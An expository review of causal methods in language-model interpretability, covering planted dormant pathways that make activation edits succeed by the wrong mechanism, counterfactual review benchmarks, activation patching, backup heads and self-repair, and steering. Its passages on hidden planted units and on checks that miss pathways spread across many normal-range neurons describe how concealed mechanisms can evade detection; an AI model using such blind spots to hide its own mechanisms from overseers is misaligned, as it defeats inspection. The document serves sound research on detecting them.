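Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit switches on only when an activation exceeds the highest value that activation reaches on any of the test prompts. The models therefore behaved as before on those prompts, but an edit that pushed an activation past that value could trigger the units. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to see which successful edits had depended on them.

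The tasks included subject–verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". In the pronoun task, when the planted pathways were of the three more visible types, 81–100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on them. The planted shortcut was easier for DAS to use than the model's own mechanism. In the agreement task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 Small but reached 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

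Liu and Chen also tested whether distance from natural activations reveals these false successes. In the pronoun task, two common measures of distance at the edited location had AUROC scores of only 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. Edits that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were, possibly because a small push was enough to trigger that pathway. Keeping an edited activation close to natural ones doesn't guarantee that the edit uses the normal pathway.

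Their own detector reruns the edited model while keeping later neurons within the ranges they have in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. For the three visible types of pathway, it scored 0.82 to 1.00 in every model.

They then applied it to the original models, with nothing planted. Among successful edits made by full patching, by shifting activations along the average difference between two groups, and by DAS, at most 0.8% relied on unusual activity in later neurons. They also prevented DAS from using the direction it would normally choose and the direction along which activations vary most. In Pythia-6.9B, it still succeeded on 24–33% of examples, depending on the task, and none of its 2,232 successes relied on such activity. The concept probably extends beyond the excluded directions, so success without them doesn't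 prove that a dormant pathway is involved.

This is the best evidence that ordinary interventions usually work through the model's own mechanism, but it has a large gap. The same check caught 80–94% of the false successes for the visible types of planted pathway, but at most 2.6% when the pathways spread their influence over 128 neurons that each stayed within its normal range. The 0.8% figure is therefore almost no evidence about pathways that depend on unusual combinations of individually normal values. Later layers may also compensate when the check restricts their inputs, which would make an edit look more dependent on unusual activity than it is.

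Qwen2.5-7B was a partial exception to the encouraging result. When Liu and Chen restricted DAS in the same way in the agreement task, 49 of its 154 successes relied on neurons outside their usual range. They describe these as candidates for a wrong mechanism because they cannot confirm it without a planted pathway.

Some of the risk seems avoidable. In GPT-2 Small, Liu and Chen penalized unusual activity in later layers while DAS searched for a direction. In the pronoun task, the share of successes that depended mainly on the visible planted pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the overall success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they excluded the model's genuine directions from the search, at least 92% of the remaining successes still went through planted pathways despite the penalty.

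How an edit gets the model to write "she" matters when a researcher claims that the model would have written "she" had it represented the person as a woman, because that claim is about the model's own use of gender. It doesn't matter to someone who only wants that output. Liu and Chen didn't test AlterRep, and their results for other linear edits are only indirect evidence about it. One direct check is to rewrite the sentence with the other value of the concept, run the model on it, and see whether the activation and output resemble those produced by the flip.

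## Counterfactual sentences and the writer's unobserved choices

Rewriting a sentence to check a flipped activation is easy when the concept is grammatical number, because grammar determines nearly everything else about the plural version. It is much harder when the concept is something the writer thought or felt. Suppose a researcher asks what a sentiment model would have predicted if a restaurant reviewer had disliked the food. The question involves two causal systems, the reviewer who wrote about the meal and the network that makes a prediction from the review.

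The writer's exogenous variables include opinions, habits of style and unrecorded circumstances, such as how rushed the writer was. A counterfactual claim in Pearl's sense requires the review the same person would have written after a bad meal, with all of these unchanged. Researchers can't run the network on that review because nobody has its text. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) points out that they never observe the counterfactual input, even though neural networks are deterministic and fully observed.

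### One review and four comparisons

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) uses the toy review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", rated 4 stars out of 5 overall. Suppose a sentiment model also predicts 4 stars, and we want to know what it would have predicted if the reviewer had disliked the food.

Suppose two kinds of diner could have written this review. One kind judges each part of the evening separately, and after a bad lobster would have written "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The other kind lets a bad meal spoil everything, and would have written "Awful dinner. Don't go." The model predicts 2 stars for the first text and 1 star for the second. If the two kinds are equally common among people who would write the original review, then had the lobster been bad, the model would have been equally likely to predict 2 stars or 1 star. Rerunning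 the network can't reduce this uncertainty, because it is about which kind of diner wrote the review.

Researchers therefore use substitutes for the missing review:

| What the researcher runs | What stays the same | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| A negative review by another diner | Nothing about this writer | How does the model rate reviews by people who disliked the food? |
| The original review with the lobster clause edited | Every other word | How would the model rate this text with that clause changed? |
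| The original review with the food concept flipped in an activation | The prompt, and the other concepts if the edit is clean | How would the model rate this review if its activation encoded dislike of the food? |
| The review this diner would have written | The diner's other opinions, style and circumstances | How would the model have rated this diner's review had they disliked the food? |

The other diner's review reflects a new draw of the writer's exogenous variables. It may not even support an interventional claim, because people who disliked their food may also have eaten in noisier or cheaper places. Choosing a review with the same opinions of the decor and the waiter removes some of these differences, but the review still comes from a different writer.

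Editing the review gives an exact answer about the network, because the network is a fixed function of its input. It answers the question about the diner only if the diner judges each thing separately. Flipping the activation involves no new text, so it leaves out the writer, and it can have the side effects described in the previous section.

### CausaLM and the process that produces a text

Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*, wrote down a structural causal model of this second system. Its equations are

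(C₀, …, C_k) = h(ε_C)

X = g(C₀, …, C_k, ε_X)

where the C's are concepts that may or may not be present in the text, X is the text, and ε_C and ε_X are independent noise. ε_X stands for everything that shapes the wording apart from the listed concepts. A counterfactual text comes from changing one concept and keeping ε_X as it was. Feder and colleagues assume that it is possible to change one concept and leave all the others untouched.

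CausaLM uses the example of a commentary on a speech by Donald Trump, published on CNN's website. To find out whether a sentiment classifier reacts to the politician or to the adjectives, one would ideally compare the article with the same article about somebody else. But the choice of politician affects the topics, the adjectives and which other politicians appear. Deleting the name isn't enough, because a classifier could probably still work out whom the article is about. CausaLM describes generating a text that differs in only one such concept as intractable in most cases.

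CausaLM alters the representation instead. Feder and colleagues train another copy of BERT with an adversarial task that makes it "forget" the concept of interest and further tasks that make it keep correlated concepts they want to control for. Two texts that differ only in the forgotten concept should have the same representation. To estimate the concept's effect, they compare the classifier's predictions from the ordinary and altered representations. If the average class probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) with one and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) with the other, the effect is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6.

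This is an interventional quantity. It averages over texts before taking absolute values, so effects in opposite directions cancel. Like erasure, it measures the absence of a concept, and a review with no opinion of the food is different from one that complains about it.

### CEBaB and its human editors

Abraham and colleagues built a benchmark, CEBaB, for testing methods like this one against edited texts. They began with 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Paid workers edited each review so that it became positive or negative about one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise), or no longer mentioned it, while keeping everything else constant. This produced 15,089 texts in all. Five workers then labelled each text for the four aspects, and five gave it an overall star rating.

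In their causal graph, an exogenous variable U represents the diner's whole situation. U influences the four aspects, and together they produce the review. The effect of a concept in one case is

effect = N(edited review) − N(original review)

where N gives the model's probabilities for the possible ratings. An explanation method has to predict this vector without seeing the edited review.

Abraham and colleagues measure the error in a method's predicted effect in three ways. Suppose a model with three classes gives (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) for the original and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for the edit, so the effect is (0.5, 0.1, −0.6). If a method predicts (0.25, 0.05, −0.3), its cosine distance is 0 because the direction is exactly right. The predicted effect is half as large as the real one, so the difference in size is 0.39. The straight-line distance, which is sensitive to both direction and size, is also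 0.39.

The table shows some of the results for BERT, trained to predict one to five stars. Lower is better.

| Method | Direction | Size | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another diner's review with matching aspect labels | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression on the aspect labels (S-Learner) | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP erasure | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
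| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

The matched review was meant as a simple baseline. For a given edit, it uses a real review by someone else whose predicted aspect labels match those the edited text should have. It was the best at predicting the size of the effect and close to the best at predicting its direction. CausaLM predicted the size no better than a random guess.

CausaLM was at a disadvantage here. Like INLP, it can only estimate the effect of removing a concept, whereas many of the edits turned praise into criticism. It also doesn't use the labels that tell the baseline which change to predict. Abraham and colleagues add that CausaLM trains a new model, while INLP and the baseline both use the original one, and they suspect that this close connection to the original model matters. The results therefore don't show that altering representations is hopeless, since INLP did about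 as well as the baseline on direction and straight-line distance. But a review by a different writer approximated an edited review better than CausaLM's altered representation did.

### What an edit keeps and what it changes

These scores depend on the quality of the edits. The editors usually changed the target as intended, and 99% of the edits had a majority label that matched the goal. It is harder to check that they kept everything else constant, and some of the examples that Abraham and colleagues print show edits that did not. To make a review of a "HOTEL restaurant" complain about noise, one worker replaced "HOTEL" with "extremely loud". The majority rating fell from 3 stars to 1, but the edit had also removed the mention of the hotel. In another case, two edits of the same review should differ only in what they convey about the ambiance. The one meant to make the ambiance negative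 reads "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!", and the one meant to hide it reads "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The second has the intended ambiance label, "not mentioned", but the overall rating is 1 star for the first and 5 for the second.

CEBaB has edits by two people for 176 combinations of review and goal, and the two wrote different texts. In most pairs, the texts' majority ratings differed by at most one star, so the choice of editor usually adds only a little noise. But agreement between editors is weak evidence of what the original writer would have written. Both editors followed the same instruction to change one thing, so they would both turn our lobster review into the separate-judgements version, even if the diner would have written "Awful dinner".

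What a writer thinks can also differ from what a reader perceives. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) models a writer who expresses one property along with others that correlate with it, and shows that data on texts and outcomes don't identify the effect of the writer's choice without further assumptions, including that readers perceive the property the writer intended. CEBaB's labels record what the workers perceived. A polite diner who hated the lobster might not mention it, and the workers would label the food "not mentioned". "Had this reviewer disliked the food" and "had this review criticised the food" are therefore different counterfactuals, and an edit addresses the second.

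*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) describes a similar difficulty in isolating one property of a text. The researcher has to approximate all the other language in the text, and a poor approximation leaves out relevant variables and biases the estimate.

Language models make text easy to edit, but they can also make changes they weren't asked for. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studied reward models, which score a chatbot's answers as a stand-in for human preferences. It used GPT-4o to rewrite answers, with instructions to change one attribute, such as sentiment, and "change *nothing* else", but GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos as well. Rewriting answers to the opposite sentiment and back again didn't restore the original distribution of rewards, so the rewriting had changed something besides sentiment.

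Their remedy is to rewrite the text a second time, changing the attribute back, and compare the two rewrites. Suppose positive sentiment adds 1 point of reward and correct spelling adds 0.5, and a positive answer full of typos scores 3. Changing only the sentiment would lower the score to 2. But the rewriter also fixes the typos, so the negative version scores 2.5, and the effect of sentiment appears to be only 0.5. Rewriting the negative version as positive gives an answer without typos that scores 3.5. The two rewrites differ by 1, which is the true effect of sentiment.

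Reber and colleagues prove that this works on average under two assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must simply add to the attribute's effect. If the rewriter fixed typos only when making an answer positive, the two rewrites in our example would score 2 and 3.5, and the estimated effect would be 1.5.

The method removes the bias by comparing two texts that both have the rewriter's spelling and formatting. This replaces the original author's choices with another set that is the same in both texts, instead of holding them fixed. This approach is sensible for estimating an average effect on a reward model, but it doesn't determine what the original author would have written.

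### Texts whose noise is on record

A researcher can avoid the problem by generating the texts. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generate texts from structural causal models that they specify, so they know every exogenous variable. They built three datasets: interviews with nurses, used to predict workplace violence; medical forum posts, used to predict a disease; and job applicants' personal statements, used to predict the applicant's quality.

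The process has three parts:

- Equations with random noise determine the concepts, such as a nurse's gender, department and seniority.
- Two more exogenous variables, a persona and a template, provide background. The persona contains a few facts about the supposed author. The templates for forum posts and personal statements come from the structure of real ones.
- GPT-4o writes the text from the concepts, persona and template. It runs at temperature zero, so its output is treated as a fixed function of these inputs.

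To create a counterfactual, Toker and colleagues keep all the noise values, the persona and the template. They saved these, so the abduction step requires no inference. They then change one concept, recompute the concepts that depend on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again.

One of their printed examples shows how a change spreads. A nurse's department depends on gender (G, which is 1 for men and 0 for women), race (R) and noise (ε):

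department = round(0.5G + 0.4R + 0.4 + ε)

where 0 is family practice, 1 intensive care, 2 psychiatry and 3 the emergency department. The nurse is an African American man (R = 0) in psychiatry. If ε was 0.8, for instance, the sum for him is 1.7, which rounds to 2. Changing his gender to female and keeping ε gives 1.2, which rounds to 1, so the counterfactual nurse works in intensive care. An editor who changed only the words that reveal gender would have left her in psychiatry.

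In the same example, the original nurse is called James, but the counterfactual interview gives the nurse no name. Nothing in the persona or template accounts for this. The missing name is part of the counterfactual only because GPT-4o wrote the interview that way. GPT-4o is also only approximately deterministic, for the same numerical reasons as any model at temperature zero. Toker and colleagues chose temperature zero because they regard sampling noise as impossible to record, though they mention the methods with shared noise as an alternative.

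Thirteen human annotators rated how much the paired texts read as if the same person had written them in two parallel worlds, giving an average of 4.44 out of 5. They could identify or infer 94% of the concept values from the texts, but only 85% in the job applications. Changing a value they could not identify or infer may leave the text unchanged.

### Edits and matches on the new benchmark

Toker and colleagues then tested explanation methods on three models that they fine-tuned on texts from this process, and on Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o without fine-tuning. They report the average of CEBaB's three distances and a score called order-faithfulness, which is the share of cases in which a method correctly identifies which of two changes has the larger effect on a class. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if ties were rare.

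| Method | Distance (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar texts, according to an encoder trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Most similar texts, according to predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Texts with the same predicted concepts, as in CEBaB's baseline | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Edit by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Linear erasure with LEACE (medical posts and fine-tuned models only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

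This reverses the earlier result on CEBaB, where edits by language models had been the best method. Toker and colleagues suggest that human and machine editors both make the smallest change that fits the instruction. If so, a benchmark that uses human edits as the right answer would give high scores to methods that imitate an editor, whether or not the edits reflect how the text came about.

The nurse example makes this plausible. To match the reference, the editing model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, would have to move the nurse to intensive care when it changes the nurse's gender to female. That move follows from coefficients that Toker and colleagues chose, so a careful human editor would miss it too. The matching methods don't have to infer it, because they search texts generated from the same equations.

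But the comparison with CEBaB doesn't isolate this cause. The texts average over 300 words, much longer than restaurant reviews. GPT-4o also wrote both texts in every reference pair, while Gemini wrote the edits, so some of the error may come from Gemini's style. The prompt matters a little too. Toker and colleagues used a prompt that lets concepts downstream of the change vary, and call it the best of four. But in their results for the job applications, a prompt that told Gemini to keep every other concept fixed did better on both scores (0.54 against 0.57 for distance, and 0.58 against 0.54 for order). The difference is too small to close the gap with matching, but it suggests that Gemini's edits were less accurate when it guessed at downstream changes.

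Part of the best matching method's success probably comes from its encoder resembling the model being explained. The encoder is a DeBERTa model trained to predict the same label as the models under study. The method's distance was 0.16 when the model to explain was also a fine-tuned DeBERTa, but 0.48 for GPT-4o, only slightly better than the 0.52 for matching on predicted concepts.

The benchmark also measures how strongly each model reacts to a concept, and the fine-tuned models' reactions can be compared with the true effects in the equations. In the nurse interviews, the true effect of gender on the outcome was 1.27, on a scale where 2 is the maximum. The effect was 1.31 for Qwen 2.5, one of the fine-tuned models, and only 0.59 for GPT-4o. Toker and colleagues say that models that weren't fine-tuned react weakly to demographic concepts because of deliberate mitigation after pretraining.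 The figures only partly fit this explanation. GPT-4o reacted to race in the nurse interviews more strongly than any other model (0.72, against a true effect of 0.48), and it reacted less than the fine-tuned models to symptoms such as headache, which nobody would have trained it to ignore. GPT-4o had never seen data from these equations, which could explain much of the difference.

### Real writers

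LIBERTy's counterfactuals are exact when GPT-4o is the writer and its equations are taken as given, though Toker and colleagues don't claim that the equations describe the world. These counterfactuals are enough to test an explanation method, because the method has to explain a model and the model's reactions to these texts are real. They can't show what a particular human reviewer would have written, because a real reviewer's noise isn't recorded.

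One could try to infer the writer's unobserved choices. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) takes a similar approach for a language model agent that acts in an environment and then reports to its user. If the user asks what would have happened with a different instruction, the system can replay the agent's random draws, because it generated them. The environment's noise is unknown, so the system estimates a distribution for it from the recorded actions and results, then simulates how the environment would have responded to the new actions. With a human-written review, the writer's choices are like the environment's noise, because they were not recorded and would have to be inferred.

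Working out what the writer of a particular happy review would have said after a bad meal requires a model of how people write reviews, and the reviews themselves can't fully test that model. Even an experiment that served bad lobster to randomly chosen diners would show only how often each kind of complaint follows a bad meal, not which kind this writer would have made. Other reviews by the same person could narrow this down, especially if some were about bad meals, but only if we assume the person's habits stayed the same from one dinner to the next.

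## What each kind of evidence shows about whether a model relies on a concept

Researchers who edit reviews or activations usually want to know whether a model relies on a concept, meaning that it uses the concept to compute its output. Suppose a model has read "The keys to the cabinet" and gives "are" a higher score than "is". Someone who says that the model relies on the subject's number could be making any of five claims:

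1. A classifier can read off the activations that the subject is plural.
2. Changing how the activations represent number changes the verb on average, over many sentences.
3. Changing the representation changed the verb in this sentence.
4. The model would not have preferred "are" in this sentence without its representation of the plural.
5. That representation is the only route by which the subject's number affects the verb.

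### From reading a concept to needing it

A probe that works on held-out sentences shows that a classifier can read a concept off the model's activations, but the model may not use that concept, as with phrase boundaries in BERT.

To show that changing the representation changes the verb on average, a researcher has to edit it in a representative set of sentences and compare the result with a control edit of the same size. Rerunning a particular sentence with the edit is enough to find out whether the edit changed the verb there, using the same random draws if the model samples its words.

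Even if the edit changes this verb, the model may not have needed the representation to choose "are". Suppose the logit for "are" is 1.0 higher than the logit for "is", with 0.2 of this lead coming from the direction that encodes number and 0.8 from other information in the sentence. A steering vector that reverses the direction's contribution and makes it five times as strong changes 0.2 to −1.0. The lead becomes −0.2, so the model chooses "is". But removing the direction leaves a lead of 0.8, so the model still chooses "are".

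Removing a representation also means choosing what to put in its place, and that choice can be just as extreme. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all replacement values on one scale. Take a neuron with activation a on the original prompt and a′ on a matching prompt with the opposite value of the concept, and let m be the midpoint between them. Replacing the activation with v then amounts to a dose of

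λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

The original activation has a dose of +1, the midpoint 0 and the matching prompt's activation −1.

Suppose a researcher ablates the neuron by setting it to zero. If the two activations are 2 and −2, zero is the midpoint, so the ablation removes the concept exactly. If they are 6 and 4, the midpoint is 5 and zero is a dose of −5, which puts the neuron five times as far from the midpoint as it originally was, on the opposite side. The claim that the model would not have preferred "are" without this neuron could be true at a dose of −5 and false at a dose of 0.

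### Two directions of patching

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains sufficiency and necessity through the direction of a patch. Patching uses a clean prompt, on which the model shows some behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't.

- Denoising copies activations from the clean run into the corrupted run. If the behaviour returns, those activations were sufficient to restore it.
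- Noising copies activations from the corrupted run into the clean run. If the behaviour disappears, those activations were necessary to maintain it.

The two tests can disagree. Suppose an output depends on two components, A and B, which both carry the right information on the clean prompt and the wrong information on the corrupted one. The output needs both components if they form an AND gate, but only one of them if they form an OR gate.

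| Circuit | Denoising A or B alone | Noising A or B alone |
|---|---|---|
| AND gate | Doesn't restore the output | Breaks the output |
| OR gate | Restores the output | Doesn't break the output |

A researcher who only denoises would miss both components of an AND gate, and one who only noises would miss both components of an OR gate.

Heimersheim and Nanda also describe a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words into "Prize". Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are necessary. Denoising a single component restores "Prize" only if that component is the neuron, because the neuron's clean value already depends on the outputs of the earlier components. A successful denoising patch therefore doesn't show that the patched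 component produces the answer by itself.

Sufficiency and necessity also depend on the pair of prompts. If the clean prompt is about Angela Merkel leading Germany and the corrupted one is about Joe Biden leading America, patching can find components that distinguish the two leaders, but not components that only establish that the answer is a country, because those behave the same way on both prompts.

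A researcher can use both directions to test whether a representation is the only route. In our example, the researcher denoises by putting the plural representation into a run on "The key to the cabinet". If the verb scores become exactly those of the plural sentence, the singular information elsewhere in the run had no effect. The researcher then noises by putting the singular representation into the plural run. If the scores become exactly those of the singular sentence, no other route took over. A representation that passes both tests is the only route for that pair of sentences, although the model could use another route for other sentences.

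Any patch that replaces a whole layer at every token passes both tests automatically, as the Eiffel Tower example showed, so the result is informative only if the patch is much smaller.

### When either cause would have been enough

Counterfactual tests can mislead even when researchers carry them out correctly. Mueller illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time and shatter it. The bottle would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown, but it would be strange to conclude that neither throw had anything to do with the bottle breaking.

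Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has two or more causes that would each have been enough on their own, and something similar could happen in a neural network. Suppose a neuron's activation can't exceed 1, and two earlier neurons each raise it to 1 on their own. Removing either one leaves the activation at 1, so a researcher who ablates one neuron at a time would conclude that neither matters, although removing both would lower the activation. Mueller warns that models may encode some kinds of concepts more redundantly than others, so these tests could systematically miss the more redundant kinds.

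However, exact overdetermination may be rare. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet found it in a large language model. Several components often contribute to an effect, but their contributions usually add up, so removing one measurably changes it.

A related pattern, preemption, does occur in language models. In the bottle example, Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, and Billy's passes through the empty space a moment later. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers. Similarly, removing one component of a language model can cause another to perform its function.

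### Backup heads and self-repair

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 Small performs a name-completion task. Over 100,000 sentences, the model's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the wrong name. Three "name mover" heads, including head 9.6, copy the right name to the output. The researchers removed all three by replacing their activations with averages from sentences containing three unrelated names.

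Removing the original name mover heads reduced the right name's lead by only 5%. Wang and colleagues then looked for heads that directly affected the output after the removal, and labeled the eight with the largest effect "backup name movers". Four of these closely resemble the original name movers. The others behave differently, and one even seems to copy the wrong name. The researchers suggest that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this.

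Leaving out the backup heads doesn't necessarily make a circuit look worse. The researchers' full circuit of 26 heads had an average lead within 0.46 of the whole model's, while a simpler circuit without the backups came within 0.1. The omission became visible only when the researchers removed the same heads from both the simpler circuit and the model, and the model's performance fell much less than the circuit's.

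The 26-head circuit passed this test when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the sets that gave the largest difference, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original lead. Testing every subset of the 26 heads would take about 67 million comparisons, so it is hard to rule out further backups.

Later studies found that this self-repair isn't unique to one task. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling an attention layer during factual recall causes another layer to increase its effect. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, this compensation made up about 70% of the lost effect, so an ablation would still show about 30% of the original component's contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found incomplete self-repair on ordinary text in models of various sizes and families. Ablating a single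 component therefore tends to understate its importance but not hide it completely.

### Holding the backup fixed

Self-repair also makes it unclear which component is responsible for the original output, the one that normally does the work or the one that compensates after an ablation. Theories of actual causation address this kind of question, because they are about what caused a particular event. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed one of these theories, and *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) uses a version that Halpern revised in 2015. In that version, X having the value x was an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

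- X did have the value x, and the outcome did happen.
- For some other value x′ and some set W of other variables, the outcome would not have happened if X had been x′ and the variables in W had kept their actual values.
- No smaller part of X meets the second condition.

If W is empty, the second condition is the ordinary counterfactual test. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) calls the variables in W witnesses. Witnesses make it possible to recognise a cause that had a backup. The table shows the test applied to the version of the bottle example in which Suzy's rock arrives first.

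| Case | Suzy's rock hits | Billy's rock hits | Bottle shatters |
|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | Yes | No | Yes |
| Suzy doesn't throw | No | Yes | Yes |
| Suzy doesn't throw, and Billy's rock still doesn't hit | No | No | No |
| Billy doesn't throw | Yes | No | Yes |

Suzy's throw is a cause because the bottle survives if we remove her throw while holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit it. Billy's throw isn't a cause because Suzy's rock hits the bottle with or without it.

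In a language model, the equivalent test is to remove a component while freezing its backups at their values from the original run. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this for the name movers in GPT-2 Small, using sentences on which the right name led by 2.57.

| Name movers | Eight backups | Lead of the right name |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 2.57 |
| Removed | Free to respond | 2.29 |
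| Removed | Frozen at their original values | About 1.72 |

Removing the name movers suggests that they contribute 0.28 to the lead, but removing them with the backups frozen lowers the lead by about 0.85.

This test works only if the researcher knows which components are the backups. Gong and colleagues prove that common measures taken on the intact model can't always distinguish a completely inactive backup from an irrelevant component. They ablated each head twice, once with the name movers present and once without them, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew when the name movers were missing. This ranking identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with at most 0.67 for methods that use only the intact model.

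The result also depends on which heads the researcher freezes. When Gong and colleagues froze the top eight heads in their own ranking instead of the eight known backups, the further loss was 0.90 instead of 0.57. Their ranking was less successful on other tasks and mechanisms. Across twelve cases, its average correlation with the repair each head provided was only 0.12.

The theory also requires a definite outcome. On a sentence that behaves like the average, the frozen-backup result would show that the name movers are a cause of the lead being above 2, but not that they caused the right name to win, because the right name still leads by 1.72.

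### Redundant causes that act together

Holding the backup fixed doesn't reveal either cause if both are active. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit the bottle at the same time, it still shatters when we remove Suzy's throw and hold Billy's at its actual value. Under Halpern's revised definition, the cause is the two throws together, and each throw is part of it. A researcher who suspects this kind of redundancy has to remove both components at once.

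Earlier versions of the definition were less strict because they allowed the other variables to take values they didn't actually have. Under those versions, Suzy's throw counts as a cause by itself, since it would have decided the outcome if Billy hadn't thrown. Wang and colleagues used similar reasoning to check whether each head belonged in their circuit. They removed some of the other heads, then measured whether removing the head in question made a further difference. Every head had an effect of at least 1% of the original lead.

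This looser test is useful for listing the components that can do the task, including backups. But a head can pass it without having contributed to the original output, just as Billy's rock could have broken the bottle but didn't.

### Whether the backups were ever switched off

Ahmad and colleagues question the idea that a backup switches on when another component fails. They asked four instruction-tuned models to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the dose of these core neurons and measured the contribution of other directions that came later in the network. For a direction r, they found that

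E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

where E_r is the direction's contribution to the verdict, own_r is a part that doesn't depend on the core neurons, and γ_r is a fixed slope. Of the 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so they contributed more as the core signal became weaker. Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights.

One neuron in Gemma-2-9B opposed the correct verdict in the original model, with a contribution of −2.1. As the researchers weakened and then reversed the core signal, the neuron's contribution rose to +3.9. This change can be explained without a switch, because the neuron was already responding to the core signal before the intervention. In GPT-2 Small's name-completion circuit, seven of the ten heads the researchers could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

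Gong and colleagues' results are compatible with this explanation. Their eight backups already contributed 0.57 directly to the right name's lead before the removal, and 1.68 afterwards. The contribution also grew gradually as the researchers removed more name movers.

The evidence supports the linear rule well only over a limited range. Lines fitted to three doses predicted results at intermediate doses reasonably well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model, but another smooth curve might predict them too. The response levels off beyond a full reversal of the core signal. The researchers also chose directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere.

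The freezing test measures the original component's contribution whether a backup takes over or a counterweight relaxes. Suppose a core neuron adds 3 to the right answer's lead, a counterweight subtracts 1 in response, and everything else adds 4, so the lead is 6. If we remove the core neuron and the counterweight relaxes to 0, the lead falls by only 2, to 4. If we freeze the counterweight at −1, the lead falls by 3, which is the core neuron's full contribution. The counterweight only stops opposing the answer and, unlike a true backup, couldn't produce it alone. The freezing test doesn't distinguish the two, so a researcher has to test that ability separately.

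### Controlling a behaviour and explaining it

Steering, like denoising, shows that adding something is sufficient to produce a behaviour. But a vector that makes a model refuse requests may not be one the model uses when it refuses without steering.

To show that the model uses the direction to refuse, the researcher should first check whether the direction is active during ordinary refusals, then remove it from those runs and see whether the model still refuses. If it does, the direction may be irrelevant or may have a backup, so the researcher has to repeat the removal with the likely backups frozen. The edits also have to avoid activating dormant pathways, because a change in output caused by one wouldn't show how the model normally refuses.

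Mueller recommends searching for causes in both directions, by ablating components when they are active and injecting high activations when they aren't. Searching both ways can find redundant components that ablation alone misses. But injection can also pick out components that the model barely uses, as when a strong steering vector changed "are" to "is", so it is better for finding candidates than for confirming them.

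Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder feature can be useful for controlling a model even if the explanation of what it does in the model is wrong. A model may also use a feature but produce the same output when the feature is removed, because of redundant pathways.

They also describe a more basic problem with editing these features. An autoencoder reconstructs an activation h only approximately, so replacing h with an edited reconstruction changes more than the chosen feature. The researcher can avoid this by adding only the intended change:

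h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

where z and z′ are the feature values before and after the edit, and D converts them back into activations. This keeps whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, but the edited activation may still be one that the model would never produce.

Explaining a model and controlling it also have different standards of success. In their survey, Mueller and colleagues say an explanation should be faithful to the original model. For editing or steering, they recommend judging mainly by performance on the intended task, along with how widely the edit works and how few components it changes. Faithfulness isn't a useful test of an edit because any edit that changes the model's behaviour satisfies it trivially.

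### When success on a task is enough

Neel Nanda and others apply this practical standard to interpretability more generally, judging methods by their success on proxy tasks. Joshi and colleagues accept that this pragmatic view addresses a real problem, since a method can score well on measures such as reconstruction accuracy without revealing much about what the model has learned.

Lamsiyah and colleagues report a comparison of two methods for controlling which language Llama 3.1 8B writes in. Steering with the average difference between groups of activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while the equivalent method using sparse autoencoder features scored 42.3. Someone who only wants to control the language can choose the better method without knowing what either represents. But the two methods used different layers, so the comparison doesn't show that the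 features caused the gap.

Practical tests can also reveal backups without identifying them. If a developer removes some attention heads to eliminate a behaviour and the behaviour persists, the developer knows the edit has failed and doesn't need a theory of actual causation to see this.

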